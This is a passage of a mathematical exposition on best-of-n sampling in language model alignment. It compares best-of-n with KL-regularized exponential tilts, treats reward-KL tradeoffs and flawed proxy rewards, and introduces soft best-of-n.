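The coins are a favorable case because each flip's score is its contribution to the total. A scorer that is inaccurate on unfinished work gives less reward for the same KL, since the bound doesn't depend on where the scores come from. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that works in steps. If it takes 50 steps and picks the best of 8 candidate actions at each one, it can end up as far as 60 nats from its reference model, while choosing among 8 complete attempts would move it at most 1.20 nats. Reaching 60 nats by choosing among complete attempts would take more than 10²⁶ of them. The agent will move less at steps where the model is nearly certain of its next action, because the 8 candidates will mostly be identical.

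## When does picking the best of n give an exponential tilt?

Best-of-n is always an exponential tilt of the reference model, but it tilts by the logarithm of the reward quantile, log F, rather than the reward itself. It matches the tilt by the raw reward only if log F increases linearly with the reward. Otherwise the match is approximate, and how close it is depends on whether one compares the two policies' KL from the reference model, their rewards, or their output distributions.

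Policies with the same KL can behave very differently. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, for a KL of 0.56 nats and an average reward of 1.53. A policy that answers A 97% of the time and B nearly all the rest also has a KL of 0.56, but its average reward is 0.03. Gui and colleagues found the same with language models. In their experiments, response length varied widely, but the estimated KL did not reflect this. Policies with the same average reward can also differ. A policy that answers C 76.5% of the time and A otherwise matches best-of-4's average reward of 1.53, but it never answers B and has a KL of 0.85.

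If a policy has the same KL from the reference policy as the tilt and nearly the same expected reward, the two distributions must be close, because the shortfall identity then bounds the KL between them. The main theorem on very long outputs uses this argument.

### The log quantile

With a continuum of outputs, best-of-n multiplies the probability of each output by n·Fⁿ⁻¹. Any positive number is the exponential of its logarithm, so

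n·Fⁿ⁻¹ = n·exp((n−1)·log F).

The KL-regularized optimum multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β)/Z. This equals the best-of-n factor, nF^(n−1), if the reward is log F, β is 1/(n−1) and Z is 1/n. Best-of-4 is therefore the exact KL-regularized optimum for the log quantile at β = 1/3, and best-of-16 is the optimum at β = 1/15. The log quantile is 0 for the best output, −0.69 for the median and −4.6 for the first percentile, whatever scale the reward model uses.

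Sessa and colleagues extend the identity to finite sets of outputs, where the same output can come up twice. The reward that makes best-of-n exactly optimal at β = 1/(n−1) is then

log F + [1/(n−1)]·log[1 + F⁻/F + … + (F⁻/F)ⁿ⁻¹],

where F⁻ is again the share of reference outputs that score strictly lower. The correction is never negative and never more than log n/(n−1). For a rare output that isn't near the bottom of the ranking, F⁻ and F are almost equal and the correction is close to its maximum. It is then nearly the same for all such outputs, and a constant has no effect on a tilt.

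With three answers, the correction matters a good deal. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026), a paper on forecasting how far optimizing a proxy reward will help people, points out that a tilt by the plain log quantile need not equal best-of-n in a finite pool, even without ties. At n = 4, the plain tilt gives the three answers probabilities of 0.15, 0.37 and 0.48, so it returns the worst answer more than twice as often as best-of-4 does. Tilting by the corrected rewards, which are −0.69 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.36 for C, reproduces best-of-4 exactly.

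These corrected rewards also show why best-of-4 isn't a tilt by the raw rewards of 0, 1 and 2. A tilt by the raw rewards multiplies the density ratio by the same factor from A to B as from B to C, because each step adds one point. Best-of-4 multiplies it by 9.3 from A to B but only 2.6 from B to C.

The paper on human-gain curves also distinguishes tilting each prompt's answers separately from tilting a pool of prompt–answer pairs. A pooled tilt can shift weight from one prompt to another, and the two procedures agree only when Z is the same for every prompt. With raw rewards, Z usually differs between prompts because some have better answers available than others. If the reward is instead each answer's log quantile within its own prompt, and there is a continuum of outputs, Z is 1/n for every prompt and the two procedures agree.

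### When the raw reward gives the same policy

Haricharan Balasundaram and Arvind Rameshwar, in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove an exact condition for best-of-n to be the tilt by the raw reward. They assume that n is at least 2 and that two independent draws never have the same reward. The two policies are then identical if and only if the reward quantile has the form

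F(r) = exp((r − b)/s) for r up to b, and F(r) = 1 above b,

for some ceiling b and some positive scale s.

The proof sets the two density ratios equal. If n·Fⁿ⁻¹ equals exp(r/β)/Z, taking logarithms shows that log F is linear in r with slope 1/(β(n−1)). Since F can't exceed 1, the line must end at some reward ceiling b. Conversely, substituting F = exp((r−b)/s) into the best-of-n formula gives an exponential tilt with β = s/(n−1).

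Under this condition, the reference model's rewards are concentrated near a maximum, b, and become exponentially rarer below it. The average reward is s below b, with 37% of outputs more than s below and 14% more than 2s below. With b = 10 and s = 1, the reference model's average reward is 9. Best-of-n divides the average shortfall by n, so best-of-4 averages 9.75. The same reward distribution gives an exponential tilt for every n, with a smaller β for a larger n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's example is an output drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 whose reward is its logarithm.

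Normally distributed rewards don't meet the condition. For a standard normal distribution, the slope of log F is 1.5 at one standard deviation below the mean, 0.8 at the mean, 0.29 at one standard deviation above it and 0.055 at two. Compared with a tilt by the raw reward, best-of-n therefore separates poor outputs from average ones more sharply, and very good outputs from excellent ones much less sharply. When β is chosen so that both policies have the same KL divergence from the reference model, the KL from best-of-n to the tilt is 0.04 nats at n = 2, 0.11 at n = 4 and 0.29 at n = 16. This gap grows with n but is modest next to the policies' KL divergence from the reference model, which is 0.19, 0.64 and 1.84 nats at the same values of n.

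Balasundaram and Rameshwar conclude that exact agreement is possible only in the continuous case. This follows from their assumption that draws never tie, which rules out finite sets of outputs. Without that assumption, exact agreement is also possible in some finite cases. We can build one by making the gaps between raw rewards proportional to the gaps between Sessa and colleagues' corrected rewards. If the three answers had rewards of 0, 1 and about 1.42, best-of-4 would exactly match the tilt at β ≈ 0.45. Unlike in the continuous case, these rewards give an exact match for only one n. For best-of-2, C's reward would need to be about 1.34.

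When the reward takes only two values, such as 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, best-of-n is always an exponential tilt, provided it breaks ties at random. Neither best-of-n nor a tilt changes the relative probabilities of two passing programs, or of two failing ones, so each policy is determined by its pass rate. Varying β can give the tilt any pass rate between the reference model's and 100%, so one value of β always reproduces best-of-n. In the earlier example, where best-of-16 raised the pass rate from 10% to 81%, best-of-16 is the exact optimum for β = 0.27.

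The matching β depends on the task. If the reference model passes half the time, best-of-16 matches the tilt at β = 0.09. On a set of tasks of mixed difficulty, best-of-16 is the KL-regularized optimum for each task, but no single β works for the whole set. In the continuous case, prompts can likewise share one β only if they have the same scale s, though their ceilings can differ.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also measure how much disagreement a finite vocabulary causes by itself. They keep the logarithmic reward that gives exact agreement in the continuous case, but allow only d equally likely outputs, at 1/d, 2/d and so on up to 1. For n of at least 4, the KL from best-of-n to the tilt is

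n/(8(n−2)d²),

plus terms that shrink at least as fast as 1/d³. For best-of-4 this is 1/(4d²), or 0.000025 nats with a hundred outputs, and doubling the vocabulary cuts it to a quarter. In this example the rounding hardly matters, but the result covers only equally likely outputs with a logarithmic reward. For other rewards the main source of disagreement is the curvature of log F, and a larger vocabulary doesn't remove it.

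### Very long outputs

Yang and colleagues instead consider a setting where the two policies approximately agree for many reward functions as outputs get longer. They assume that the reference model draws m tokens independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is the sum of fixed scores for those tokens. They also assume that no token's probability is too close to zero and that no two tokens have the same probability or the same score. They set the KL budget to δ nats per token, or mδ in total, and choose n = exp(mδ), so that log n, the upper bound on best-of-n's KL, equals the budget.

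Their proof starts from the share of each token in the text, which information theorists call the text's type. For coin flips, the type is the share of heads. Under these assumptions, the order of the tokens affects neither the text's probability nor its reward, so both depend only on its type.

By Sanov's theorem, the probability that the reference model produces a particular type falls exponentially with length, at a rate equal to the type's KL from the reference token distribution. Among exp(mδ) draws, types with a KL below δ therefore appear many times, while those above δ almost never appear. Best-of-n picks the highest-reward type that appears, so it approximately solves the constrained problem for a single token, whose solution is the exponential tilt. For a fair coin with one point per head and δ = 0.131, types with a KL below δ have up to 75% heads. Best-of-n returns a sequence with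 close to 75% heads, and the tilted policy flips a coin that lands heads 75% of the time.

The number of possible types grows only polynomially with length, so the chance that the selected sample has any of the improbable types is negligible. The average reward per token under best-of-n therefore converges to the tilt's. Both policies also stay within the budget mδ, so the shortfall identity applies, and the KL from best-of-n to the tilt, divided by m, goes to zero.

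The agreement is surprising because the tilt draws its tokens independently and best-of-n doesn't. Yang and colleagues give an example with two-token texts, a three-token vocabulary and n = 2. Under best-of-2, the highest-scoring token appears in each position with probability 0.334. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078, because a text with a good first token can win with a lower-scoring second token.

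Real language models don't choose tokens independently, and Yang and colleagues left open whether their result required independence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that it also holds when each token can depend on a fixed number of preceding tokens and the reward is a sum of scores for each token in its context. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of each next token by the exponential of its score and by a factor for the reward likely to come from the rest of the text. Far from the end of the text, these adjusted probabilities stop depending on position. The proof uses the shares of transitions from one context to the next instead of the shares of single tokens, and again shows that with n = exp(mδ), the KL between the policies divided by m goes to zero.

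This brings the theorem closer to language models, though perhaps mostly in form. It requires that the model can eventually get from any context to any other, which a model that can end its answer can't do. The limit also assumes texts long enough to revisit the same contexts many times, but a typical answer from a current model fits entirely inside the model's context window, so no context recurs. The reward must also be additive. Balasundaram and Rameshwar mention repetition penalties and control of particular attributes as rewards that fit, but a reward model that gives a whole answer one score need not be additive.

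### Per token and in total

Yang and colleagues' theorem shows that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the number of tokens m, tends to zero. The total KL can still grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than m. The theorem is therefore weaker than their abstract, which concludes that "the two distributions must be close in KL divergence", and their text, which says that the KL itself tends to zero.

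It does grow in the coin example, which falls under the Markov version of the theorem once a constant added to the scores makes them positive. The tilt gives 75% heads, and the theorem's n at δ = 0.131 is about 8 for 16 flips:

| Flips (m) | n | Heads under best-of-n | Total KL from best-of-n to the tilt (nats) | KL per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 67.6% | 0.38 | 0.024 |
| 64 | 4,324 | 72.4% | 0.78 | 0.012 |
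| 256 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 74.1% | 1.38 | 0.005 |

The KL per flip roughly halves each time the length quadruples, as the theorem predicts, but the total KL keeps rising. For very long sequences, the total grows roughly as half the logarithm of the length.

This is because selection makes the score vary much less than a tilt does. The number of heads under best-of-n has a standard deviation of about 1.2 at all three lengths, because the selected sequence always scores close to the best that n draws can reach. Under the tilt, the standard deviation is 1.7 for 16 flips, 3.5 for 64 and 6.9 for 256. With 256 flips, best-of-n returns between 188 and 192 heads 97% of the time, compared with 27% for the tilt. The average flip is the same under both policies, but a single long sequence is often enough to tell which policy produced it.

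The chance of an unusually low average score shrinks much faster with length under best-of-n than under the tilt. In the course of their proof, Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the probability that best-of-n falls short of its limiting score by a fixed amount per token has an upper bound of the form exp(−exp(mγ)), where m is the length and γ is positive. For the tilt, the same probability shrinks only exponentially. This contradicts, for low scores, Yang and colleagues' conjecture that the chance of an unusual average score shrinks at the same exponential rate for both policies. In the example with 256 flips, the tilt produces fewer than 187 heads 21% of the time, and best-of-n does so about once in 16 million tries.

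The theorem is also limited by how large n must be. Matching the tilt takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ draws in the last row of the table. Even at 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer would need e²⁰ (about 485 million) draws. Nobody runs best-of-n with that many draws, so in practice n stays fixed while answers get longer.

With n fixed, the per-token statement is still true but not very informative. The KL of best-of-16 from the reference model is at most 1.84 nats for answers of any length, so the KL per token goes to zero as answers get longer, as it would for any other policy with the same total KL. If the reward is a sum over many independent tokens, its distribution approaches a bell curve, and the total KL from best-of-n to the tilt approaches the values given earlier for bell-shaped rewards (0.11 nats for best-of-4 and 0.29 for best-of-16) rather than zero.

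Later papers don't always state these conditions. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that best-of-n "asymptotically optimizes" the KL-regularized objective but omits the assumptions. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the closeness holds for bounded rewards under regularity assumptions. With unbounded rewards, Z can be infinite, and then there is no tilted policy for best-of-n to approximate.

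### Small cases at equal KL

Yang and colleagues also tested short outputs numerically, with no assumption about length. They generated random reference distributions and rewards over a finite set of outcomes, gave the tilt the same KL budget as best-of-n, and measured the KL divergence between the tilt and best-of-n. With more than 1,000 outcomes, it was below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it was below 0.5 nats. They call the first result striking but don't explain it.

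The near-perfect agreement that Yang and colleagues report may be partly due to how they generated the rewards, which the paper doesn't describe. They define the reward of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability under a second random distribution. A common shortcut for generating such a distribution is to draw a uniform random number for each outcome and divide by the total. The reward is then the logarithm of a uniform number plus a constant, the case in which Balasundaram and Rameshwar later proved perfect agreement. Another standard method draws uniformly from all possible distributions over the outcomes. If the rewards are generated that way, independently of the reference probabilities, best-of-4 stays about 0.045 nats from the tilt however many outcomes there are. That is above the bound that Yang and colleagues report, so they probably used something closer to the shortcut.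 If so, the agreement is mostly a property of the simulated rewards and gives little indication of how close the two policies are under a real reward model.

The three answers, with their evenly spaced rewards, are a small case without this advantage. For each n, the table compares best-of-n with the tilt by the raw reward that has the same KL from the reference model:

| n | KL from the reference model (nats) | Best-of-n: A, B, C | Tilt: A, B, C | Average reward, best-of-n | Average reward, tilt | KL from best-of-n to the tilt (nats) |
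|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.25, 0.39, 0.36 | 0.28, 0.32, 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.06, 0.35, 0.59 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.65 | 1.53 | 1.55 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 0.00002, 0.028, 0.972 | 0.0008, 0.026, 0.973 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.0008 |

At n = 16 the two policies are nearly identical because both almost always answer C. As n grows, best-of-n and the tilt both converge on the highest-scoring output, so any difference has to occur at intermediate n.

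Best-of-4's average reward is 0.02 lower than the tilt's, a difference of about 1.4% that would be hard to detect in an experiment. The distributions differ more visibly, with best-of-4 giving B 35% of the time and the tilt 25%. Best-of-4 gives both the worst answer (6% against 10%) and the best answer (59% against 65%) less often than the tilt. If C's reward were 20, a tilt with the same β would give C almost every time, while best-of-4's probabilities would not change.

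## How much reward does best-of-n get for its KL?

Best-of-n gets nearly all the reward that any policy could get at the same KL. Its win rate is less than one percentage point below the highest possible. When the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve, its gain in average reward is 91% to 93% of the largest possible gain for n between 2 and 64. Both results assume that the reward measures what people want. Two recent papers reach opposite conclusions about whether best-of-n makes the best use of a reward that is a flawed proxy.

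### Win rate

Gui and colleagues judge policies by win rate because people's comparisons show which of two answers is better but not by how much. For example, if all rewards are positive, squaring them would change their averages without changing which answer wins any comparison. A reward model does score answers numerically, but only by assuming a formula that links the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

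With a continuum of outputs, an output at quantile F beats a fresh output of the reference model with probability F, so the win rate is the average quantile. Finding the highest win rate at a given KL is then the constrained problem with F in place of the reward, and its solution is an exponential tilt with density ratio

exp(c·F)/Z, where Z = (e^c − 1)/c.

The constant c plays the part of 1/β. Gui and colleagues work out both quantities for this policy:

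win rate = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c,

KL = c·(win rate) − log[(e^c − 1)/c].

Choosing c so that the KL equals that of best-of-n gives the comparison:

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate, best-of-n | Highest possible win rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% | 0.01 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.46% | 98.46% | 0.0002 |

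Best-of-n tilts the base policy by log F, and the optimum tilts it by F. Near the top of the ranking, log F is almost equal to F − 1, and a constant has no effect on a tilt, so the two policies assign similar probabilities to the outputs that best-of-n usually returns when n is large. They differ more on lower-ranked outputs. At n = 2, the optimum with the same KL makes the worst output about a quarter as probable as under the base policy and the best output 2.5 times as probable, while best-of-2 never returns the worst output and doubles the probability of the best.

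The result barely depends on rewards being continuous. With the three answers A, B and C, counting ties as half a win, best-of-2 wins 64.0% of the time and the best policy at the same KL wins 64.2%. The result does depend on KL being the constraint. If the density ratio can't exceed 4 instead, the best policy is to sample from the top quarter of outputs. That policy uses KL less efficiently than best-of-10, which wins 90.9% of comparisons instead of 87.5% at almost the same KL (1.40 nats against 1.39).

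### The square-root ceiling

Average reward depends on the scale of the reward, so a general result needs an assumption about how the reference model's rewards vary. Suppose they follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. No policy's penalized objective exceeds β·log Z, whatever β is. If K is the policy's KL, this means

E_π[r] ≤ β·K + β·log Z,

which information theorists know as the entropy inequality. For a bell curve, log Z = μ/β + σ²/(2β²), so

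E_π[r] − μ ≤ β·K + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β at once, so we can pick the β that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is σ/√(2K). The two terms are then equal, and

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ√(2K).

The exponential tilt reaches this ceiling exactly. It shifts the bell curve up by σ²/β without changing its width, and its KL is σ²/(2β²) nats. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL, so doubling it takes four times the KL. Researchers measured the same square-root growth in 2022 in models trained by reinforcement learning.

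Mroueh proves the ceiling for any sub-Gaussian reward, meaning one whose log Z is at most the bell curve's value for every β, positive or negative. Rewards between −m and m qualify, with σ = m. A better training algorithm can't exceed the ceiling, because the proof depends on the policy only through its KL. Only a reference model whose rewards have fatter tails can raise it. For best-of-n, substituting the bound on the KL gives a ceiling of σ√(2(log n − (n−1)/n)), which is slightly lower than the textbook bound of σ√(2·log n) on the expected maximum of n draws.

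### Best-of-n on a bell curve

How close best-of-n comes to the ceiling follows from the average of the largest of n bell-curve draws. The gains below are in units of σ:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain, best-of-n | Largest possible gain at this KL | Share | KL the optimum needs to match best-of-n's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 91% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% | 0.53 |
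| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 92% | 1.56 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 93% | 2.75 |

Best-of-n gains 7% to 9% less reward than the tilt at the same KL because some of its KL comes from narrowing the reward distribution. When σ = 1, the KL of best-of-n is exactly the sum of two parts. The first is half the square of its gain, which accounts for the shift in the mean. The second is the KL divergence of its rewards from a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. For best-of-16, the first part is 1.56 nats and the second is 0.28. Its rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with 1 for the tilt.

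A tilt gets more of its average from very high scores, because its density ratio has no upper limit, while that of best-of-n can't exceed n. At the KL of best-of-16, the tilt scores more than three standard deviations above the reference average 14% of the time, compared with 2% for best-of-16. As n grows, best-of-n's share of the tilt's gain at the same KL rises toward 100%, but it is still only about 96% at a million draws. Returns also diminish fast, and doubling the gain of best-of-16 takes nearly 3,000 draws.

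The share of the maximum possible reward gain that best-of-n gets at a given KL depends as much on the reward distribution as on best-of-n itself. Win rate corresponds to rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, where best-of-2 gets 95% of the possible gain and best-of-4 gets 99%. If the log of a reward's quantile is linear in the reward, best-of-n is exactly the exponential tilt that maximizes reward for its KL, so the share is 100%.

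Best-of-n falls further short of the optimal policy when the spread of rewards differs across prompts. Suppose rewards are normally distributed on every prompt, with σ = 1 on half of the prompts and σ = 3 on the other half. Best-of-4 has a KL of 0.64 nats on every prompt and raises reward by 2.06 on average. The optimal policy with the same average KL uses one β for all prompts. Its KL is 0.13 nats on the σ = 1 prompts and 1.15 on the σ = 3 prompts, and it raises reward by 2.52 on average. Best-of-4 gets 82% of that gain. Win rate doesn't reveal this shortfall, because the policy that maximizes win rate, like best-of-n, has the same KL on every prompt.

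### What a limited number of comparisons can buy

So far, best-of-n has selected outputs using the true reward. If it instead uses a proxy that is within ε of the true reward on every output, Mroueh shows that the true gain differs from the proxy gain by at most 2ε times the total variation distance between best-of-n and the reference model, which is below 1. But we can't guarantee that a learned reward model is accurate on every output, so it is more realistic to start from the data it was trained on.

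*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives a ceiling on the gain in true reward from M comparisons. In its model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy with a KL budget of K nats then gains at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first term in the minimum is the ceiling derived above. For the second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so their expected reward is only the mean. At best, the policy returns the highest of about 2pM draws from the bell curve, which averages at most σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

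The proof that a policy can come close to this ceiling uses a form of best-of-n. In the proof, annotators compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which gives their full ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the relevant answers and returns the highest-ranked one, so its KL is at most K nats. For large K and M, its gain approaches σ√(2·min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling in the limit.

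The amount of KL worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons make it worth using about 2.3 more nats, or roughly ten times as many draws. The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls when optimization goes too far. The proxy in the proof is the exact expected reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the average true reward. A decline must come from errors in the trained reward model beyond those caused by limited data.

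The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, rather than human judges, as the source of true reward. This model compared pairs of answers that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had written to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxy reward models, using between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the peak gain in true reward. They repeated the evaluation with the exponential tilt, weighting the same answers by exp(proxy reward/β). In some runs, they also added noise to the comparisons, which changed about a third of the labels.

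The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that a curve of the form a + b·√(log M) accounts for:

| Proxy size (parameters) | Comparisons | Best-of-n | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

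Curves that grow with M or √M fit much worse (0.571 and 0.803 for best-of-n with the smallest proxy and exact comparisons). A curve in log M is harder to rule out, since it reached 0.990 in the same case. With noisy comparisons, it fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy and slightly worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, so the two curves look much alike. With exact comparisons, √(log M) fit significantly better for both larger proxies.

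Best-of-n and the tilt follow the same law in these data, as expected if the comparisons are the bottleneck. But R² measures a curve's shape, not its height, so these figures don't show which method gets more true reward. The tilt was also idealized, applied to a fixed pool of answers without training.

### Is best-of-n the best way to use a flawed proxy?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n is generally not the best method when the goal is average true reward. They measure the proxy's error ε as the root-mean-square gap between proxy and true reward over the reference model's outputs. An algorithm's regret is how far its average true reward falls short of a chosen good policy's. The regret depends on the coverage C of this policy, called the comparator, which is the average density ratio over the comparator's own outputs.

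They first show that any algorithm, however many outputs it draws, has regret of at least ε√C/4 for some rewards. Because log C is at least the comparator's KL from the reference model, a regret guarantee of order ε√C grows by a factor of at least 1.65 for every nat of that KL. The possible gain grows only with the square root of the KL if rewards are bell-shaped.

Best-of-n can fall well short of this standard. If rewards lie between 0 and R, its regret is at most of the order of

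R·C·log(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks with n, because more draws are more likely to include something as good as the comparator's output. The second grows because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as probable, so the average squared error among its winners can be n times ε². The best compromise is an n of order (R·C·log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which gives regret of order ε^(2/3), ignoring other factors. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n cannot achieve a better rate, since for every n there is a case with small C in which its regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. For ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times the 0.001 that a better algorithm could reach.

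The result for best-of-n is better if the comparator's largest density ratio, C∞, is also small. With n of about C∞·log(R/ε), the regret of best-of-n is at most of order ε√(C∞·log(R/ε)), which has the same dependence on ε as the best possible regret, up to the logarithm. But C∞ can be enormous even when C is not. For example, if the comparator shifts a normal distribution of rewards up by one standard deviation, its average density ratio is e ≈ 2.7, but the ratio has no upper bound.

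The algorithm that does reach ε√C, which Huang and colleagues call inference-time pessimism, replaces the KL penalty with the χ² divergence, which is based on the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. The optimal density ratio is then (proxy reward − λ)/β, or zero where that is negative, with λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm draws outputs and accepts each with a probability proportional to this ratio. In best-of-n, n controls both caution and computation, but here β controls caution and n affects only computation, so for a fixed β the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n. Huang and colleagues note that the KL-regularized optimum can also miss the ε√C rate no matter how β is chosen, so their result gives no reason to prefer a KL-trained policy to best-of-n.

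*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* reaches the opposite conclusion by measuring regret in win rate. It defines the proxy's pairwise error, δ, as the average disagreement between proxy and true reward about which of two reference outputs is better. Its measure of coverage is also less sensitive to rare outputs. For a given M, it adds up, over all outputs, any amount by which the comparator's probability exceeds M times the reference probability. For the shifted bell curve, this total is 0.07 at M = 4 and 0.003 at M = 16, even though the largest density ratio is infinite.

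With these definitions, the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most of the order of

n·δ·log(1/δ) + (total excess at M = n/log(1/δ)).

The paper also proves a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm. When the reference model has a continuum of outputs, there are rewards and a comparator for which the regret is at least of order M·δ plus the total excess at M, minimized over M. In the proof, a small set of outputs is better than the proxy indicates. The comparator makes that set M times as probable as the reference model does, but the algorithm cannot find it. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes within a logarithmic factor of this bound.

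### Why the verdicts differ

A made-up case shows how the two analyses differ. Suppose 99% of the reference model's outputs have a true reward of 0.5 and the proxy scores them correctly. The other 1% have a true reward of 0.49, but the proxy scores them at 0.5001. The root-mean-square error is about 0.001. Best-of-100 returns an overrated output 63% of the time, because one among its 100 draws is enough, and this lowers average reward by about 0.0063. Inference-time pessimism with β = 0.001 returns one only 1.1% of the time, because their proxy scores are just 0.0001 higher than the rest, and this lowers average reward by 0.0001.

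Best-of-n uses only the ranks of the scores and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Under the assumption of Huang and colleagues, the size is informative, because a small average squared error makes large false advantages very rare. A large advantage can therefore be trusted more than a small one.

The same mistake looks much worse in terms of win rate. The overrated outputs lose to 99% of the others, so the win rate of best-of-100 against the reference model drops from 50% to 19%. The pairwise error is 2%, and it would still be 2% if the proxy had scored the overrated outputs at 1 instead of 0.5001, but pessimism at β = 0.001 would then return only those outputs. If all we know about a proxy is that it usually gets the order right, the size of the gap between two scores is uninformative, so using only the ranking loses no information. The later paper proves that, for win rate, the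 pessimistic algorithm can be worse than a simple rank-based rule by any factor, even with the best β.

One argument for win rate is that most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so nobody ever observes a numerical true reward. That is a good reason to distrust squared error as a measure, but perhaps not to ignore the size of rewards. The usual training method fits differences in score to how often people prefer one answer to another, which gives those differences some meaning. Win rate also counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as the same loss, so average reward is the better guide where rare outputs can do serious harm.

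There is no dispute on pass-or-fail tasks. The ideal comparator samples evenly from the correct answers, so all its outputs have the same density ratio and C equals C∞. Average reward and win rate also rank policies the same way. Huang and colleagues use this to explain why their experiments on math and multiple-choice questions often showed no significant difference between the methods. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference model and a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8192 lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, of 7 billion parameters, best-of-8192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. The comparison favored pessimism because the researchers chose the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

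Both papers find that a large n can make best-of-n worse, and the later one proposes a simple fix. The algorithm draws n outputs and returns one at random from the top n/M, instead of the highest. Its density ratio is then bounded by M regardless of n, so its regret is at most of order M·δ plus the total excess at M plus 1/n. Increasing n can only improve this bound, but the user still has to choose M, and the right value depends on how wrong the proxy is.

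## Can selection be changed to sample the tilted distribution itself?

If the selection step picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled reward, the output distribution approaches the exponential tilt by the raw reward as n grows. Rejection sampling matches the tilt exactly when the reward has a known upper bound. Neither method needs training, but both need at least roughly e^K draws, where K is the KL divergence of the tilt from the reference model in nats.

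### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference model and scores them, as best-of-n does. It then returns the ith output with probability

exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/λ),

where λ is a positive number called the temperature. As λ shrinks to zero, the highest-scoring output takes all the probability and the procedure becomes best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform, and a uniformly chosen draw is an ordinary output of the reference model.

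Suppose four draws from the three-answer model are A, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1 their weights are 1, 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which sum to 12.11. The rule returns C with probability 61%, B with probability 22% and each A with probability 8%, while best-of-4 would always return C. The probability of C rises above 99.99% at λ = 0.1 and falls to 28% at λ = 10.

Sampling the tilted distribution directly would require Z, a sum over every possible output. Soft best-of-n uses the average weight of the n candidates in place of Z. As n grows with λ fixed, its output distribution approaches the tilt with β = λ. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove this for bounded rewards in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves it assuming only that Z is finite.

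*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives another derivation of the rule, as the way of choosing among the n candidates that maximizes the average score plus λ times the entropy (randomness) of the choice. This is the KL-regularized problem restricted to the n candidates, with a uniform choice among them as the reference.

Averaged over all possible batches, soft best-of-4 at λ = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.34 and 0.40. The tilted distribution gives them 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The rule returns C too rarely partly because 41% of batches contain no C, and partly because a C in the batch raises the average weight that the rule divides by.

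### How fast it approaches the tilt

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL from the tilt to soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + (C − 1)/n),

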